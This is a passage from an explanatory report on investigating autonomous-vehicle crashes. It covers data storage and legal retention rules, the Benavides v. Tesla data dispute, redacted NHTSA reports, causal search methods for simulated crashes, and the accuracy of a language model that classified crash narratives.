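Replaying one module at a time can also hide a fault. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes a failure in which direct sunlight blinded the camera. The perception module correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner used that information poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either module alone would have missed the problem. Replaying the planner would also have missed it if the log had kept only the most likely position.

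### Editing objects, editing images and storing both

An engineer can correct the van's speed in an object list by changing a few numbers. If the model uses camera images instead, the engineer has to redraw the van in a new position in every image and keep the edits consistent. Four seconds of video from eight cameras at 30 frames per second contain 960 images. A three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, built from the recording, can make the editing easier, but engineers need to check that the model produces the same trajectory from the unedited reconstruction as from the original images.

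From stored raw data such as video, engineers can later compute a new object list with a better detector, or notice a police officer's raised palm that the old list had no field for. They can't do either from the old object list alone, because they can't turn it back into video.

The table gives storage estimates for a car with eight two-megapixel cameras and one lidar sensor that returns a million points per second. The object list has 100 objects, each with three predicted paths, and updates ten times a second. The feature map is the size of UniAD's, saved ten times a second.

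| Data | 30 seconds | One hour |
|---|---|---|
| Object list | 18 MB | 2.2 GB |
| Compressed video | 300 MB | 36 GB |
| Lidar points | 480 MB | 58 GB |
| Internal feature map | 6.1 GB | 740 GB |
| Uncompressed video | 21.6 GB | 2.6 TB |

A cheap memory card can hold even uncompressed video of the half-minute before a crash, so limited storage is a poor reason for losing that record. If engineers can replay the drive exactly, the car does not need to save its feature maps either, because the software will compute them again.

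Storage is a bigger problem for mistakes that the car doesn't detect. A collision can trigger the car to save its data, but illegally passing a school bus may not. By the time someone complains, the car may have overwritten the video. A list of the objects the car detects over an eight-hour day takes up only about 17 gigabytes, so a company could keep the list for every drive and save video only for selected moments.

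### What the law requires companies to keep

| Rule | What it requires | Who can read the data |
|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder rule | Speed, accelerator and brake use before a crash, if the car has a recorder | The owner, or others with consent, a court order or federal investigative authority |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | A written report | NHTSA, and the public except for redactions |
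| UN Regulation 157 | A log of when the system was driving and what it asked of the driver | Whoever national law allows |
| EU vehicle rules | An event data recorder, and for fully automated vehicles also an event log and reports on safety in use | National authorities, within limits |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Data that regulations under the Act specify | Regulators and statutory inspectors |

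The US recorder rule covers the last five seconds before a crash, with two readings per second. A December 2024 amendment extends this to 20 seconds, with ten readings per second, and sets September 2027 as the first compliance date. Manufacturers must make sure a tool for reading the data is commercially available. These recorders show what the car did but not what its software detected.

California's law comes closer to requiring the data needed for replay. Autonomous vehicles must store their sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. This preserves the planner's main input, but an investigator would still need the software to replay its decisions.

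NHTSA uses its order to find out about crashes rather than to collect evidence. Companies must report a crash within five days if the automation was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They have additional reporting duties for automated driving systems, including for some crashes that only damage property. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that each report takes two hours, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time, which is hardly enough time for a replay. Companies must pass on important new information that reaches them, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that they don't have to look for it.

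In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, sought approval to extend it for three years and said it was planning a regulation to make it permanent. It rejected requests for independent verification of the reports, arguing that verification would delay them and add to the companies' work. If a report raises concerns, the agency can demand more information, as it did when it asked Waymo for planned paths and explanations of decisions. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

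UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The car must log events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a collision. The log must have room for 2,500 entries, meant to cover about six months. It can show whether the human or the system was driving, but it doesn't record the reason for a manoeuvre. A newer UN regulation covers automated driving more broadly. The draft that a working party sent for a vote in June 2026 relies on the manufacturer's safety case, audits of how it manages safety, tests, and monitoring of cars in use.

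In the EU, event data recorders must not identify the car or its owner, and authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles adds monitoring after approval to check whether a system remains safe on the road (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025). Authorities can also retest cars already on the market. The EU's AI Act has requirements for record-keeping and transparency, but these apply to cars only through later changes to vehicle law.

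Britain's Act provides for inspectors who can enter premises and demand information after an incident. Their task is to find causes and reduce future risk, not to assign blame. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

None of these rules appears to require cars to store a network's internal states or an explanation of each decision. Leaving out the internal states is reasonable if investigators can recompute them. A rule requiring companies to keep the inputs, random seeds and old software versions would therefore be more useful.

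### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

Fernández Llorca et al. warn that investigators may need the manufacturer's help to obtain data, and special software to interpret them. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how serious these problems can be.

In 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot driver assistance switched on drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her companion. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Within minutes, the car sent video and other data to Tesla and deleted its own copy.

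Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it couldn't find the data they asked for. An expert working for the lawyers eventually recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla acknowledged that it had a copy on its servers but denied hiding it deliberately. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages.

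The lawyers in this dispute needed a recording that the car had already made, and a more interpretable planner would not have helped them get it.

### Redacted reports and secret answers

NHTSA publishes the reports it receives, but companies can ask it to withhold three fields: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative of the crash. Outsiders can't compare crashes before and after an update without the version, and they may not know what happened without the narrative.

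*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons they were stationary, and the file on the system's Dutch approval isn't public either. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another case, in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's report confirmed that driver assistance was on, but it also contained redactions.

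Tesla doesn't withhold every narrative. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, in which an automated Tesla drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. A readable narrative may still contain little about the software. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14044*, a Waymo narrative with the street names and exact date removed, describes the movements of the Waymo car and an SUV near a red light. It doesn't include what the Waymo car had predicted, so an investigator would need another source for that.

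The secrecy covers approval as well as crashes. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and the agency sent Tesla 21 questions. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's answers contains no information.

NHTSA can read what companies redact, so the redactions mainly affect researchers, journalists, victims and state governments. Consumer Reports (2026), an insurance research institute and the transport departments of Virginia and Texas were among those who commented to the agency on the reports' accuracy or public access to them. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential.

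Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, since network weights are valuable and a full log can reveal a passenger's home address. But secrecy can cancel out the benefits of an interpretable design. For example, one company might build a planner that decides through named concepts, then redact the concept scores after a crash. Another might use an opaque camera model but let investigators choose edits to the recording and watch the replay in a secure room. Investigators could test a suspected cause at the second company, but at the first they would have to rely on the company's own account.

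Even a supervised replay requires proof that the company is using the original software and data. Straight after a crash, a company could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of both, which is a short code computed from the files. The code would reveal nothing useful about the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. NHTSA considered technical measures of this kind to be outside the scope of a reporting order, so they would need a separate rule.

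### Searching for the obstacles behind a crash

Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause. If either of two obstacles alone would have made a car swerve, the car still swerves when only one is removed, so neither appears to be a cause. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) address this in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* by testing groups of obstacles.

Their method, from King's College London, looks for the smallest group *S* that satisfies

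crash(*S*) = crash(*V*)

where *V* is the full set of obstacles and crash(*S*) is the result of a simulation in which only the obstacles in *S* remain. Two crashes count as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. This matters because a car that avoids one obstacle after an edit may simply hit another. The method also excludes obstacles that the car never observed.

Testing every group takes many simulations, so the researchers developed a faster search. It first removes random groups of obstacles and records which removals prevent the original crash. An obstacle's responsibility score is 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest crash-preventing group that includes it. The search then adds obstacles back in order of their scores until the original crash returns. An optional last step removes any obstacles that weren't needed to reproduce the crash.

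The researchers tested this on 32 crashes of a simulated car with a neural-network controller. The table gives medians for the smallest and largest scenes.

| Search | Simulations, 6 obstacles | Simulations, 15 obstacles | Obstacles in explanation, 15-obstacle scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group | 64 | 1,152 | 3 |
| Guided by 200 samples, with last step | 237 | 399 | 3 |
| Guided by 100 samples, without last step | 105 | 109 | 9.5 |

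The table supports a more modest claim than the "orders of magnitude" less computation reported in King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026). With 15 obstacles, the guided search that kept explanations short cut the number of simulations by about two-thirds. The other guided search cut it tenfold, but its explanations were three times as long. With six obstacles, both were slower than testing every group.

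The method can show that a few obstacles were enough to cause a particular simulated crash. It doesn't show that removing one of them would have prevented the crash, a question Elimelech and colleagues leave to future work. It also can't show why the network reacted as it did.

In a follow-up, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) move obstacles instead of only removing them. They change the responsibility score to 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the smallest change found that prevents the crash. In one scene, removing any of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so the old method gave all five the same score. The new scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three highest belonged to the obstacles that were enough to reproduce the crash. Across two simulators, the new scores consistently led to an explanation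 in fewer runs.

Both methods need a simulator that gives the same result each time, and neither paper tests its method on a real crash. An investigator would first have to build a simulation that reproduced the crash with the original software. Moving an obstacle is much easier in an object list than in camera footage.

### Inferring causes from crash reports

Investigators without sensor data can still look for patterns in written reports. *CRASH* (Silva, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) used a language model to process 2,168 reports from NHTSA's database. The model classified each crash by whether the automated vehicle had contributed, whether it had reacted late, the main cause and which part of the system had failed.

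The database originally had 7,892 reports. The researchers removed those with missing or redacted narratives. This cut the driver-assistance reports from 2,582 to 352, but the automated-driving reports only from 1,790 to 1,764. The results therefore describe robotaxis much better than driver assistance, and they largely exclude companies that redact their narratives.

According to the model, the system was the main cause in 69 percent of crashes. It attributed 1,245 crashes, or 57 percent of the total, to perception. Five researchers from the same group checked a sample of 50 cases:

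| Question | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the automated vehicle contribute? | 86% | 54% |
| Did it react late? | 84% | 34% |
| What was the main cause? | 76% | 42% |
| Which part of the system failed? | 46% | 22% |

The scoring was lenient because an answer counted as correct if one reviewer approved it, even if another disagreed. The perception figure depends on the last question, which the model got wrong more often than right. For that question, reviewers judged that up to 68 percent of cases lacked enough information for a firm answer.

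The model's instructions probably made this worse. It could answer "insufficient information" when asked whether the vehicle had contributed, but not when asked which part had failed. A narrative in which a car hits a cyclist is consistent with a missed detection, a wrong prediction or a bad plan. To an outsider, Motional's cyclist fault could easily have looked like a perception failure.

Researchers can use language models to answer simpler questions from the same kind of text. Alam, Zhang and colleagues used one to analyze 970 California collision reports from 2014 to 2026 and found that rear-end crashes involving a stopped autonomous vehicle were the largest group, at 27 percent. A witness could confirm that kind of classification, but identifying a perception failure requires the car's own data.
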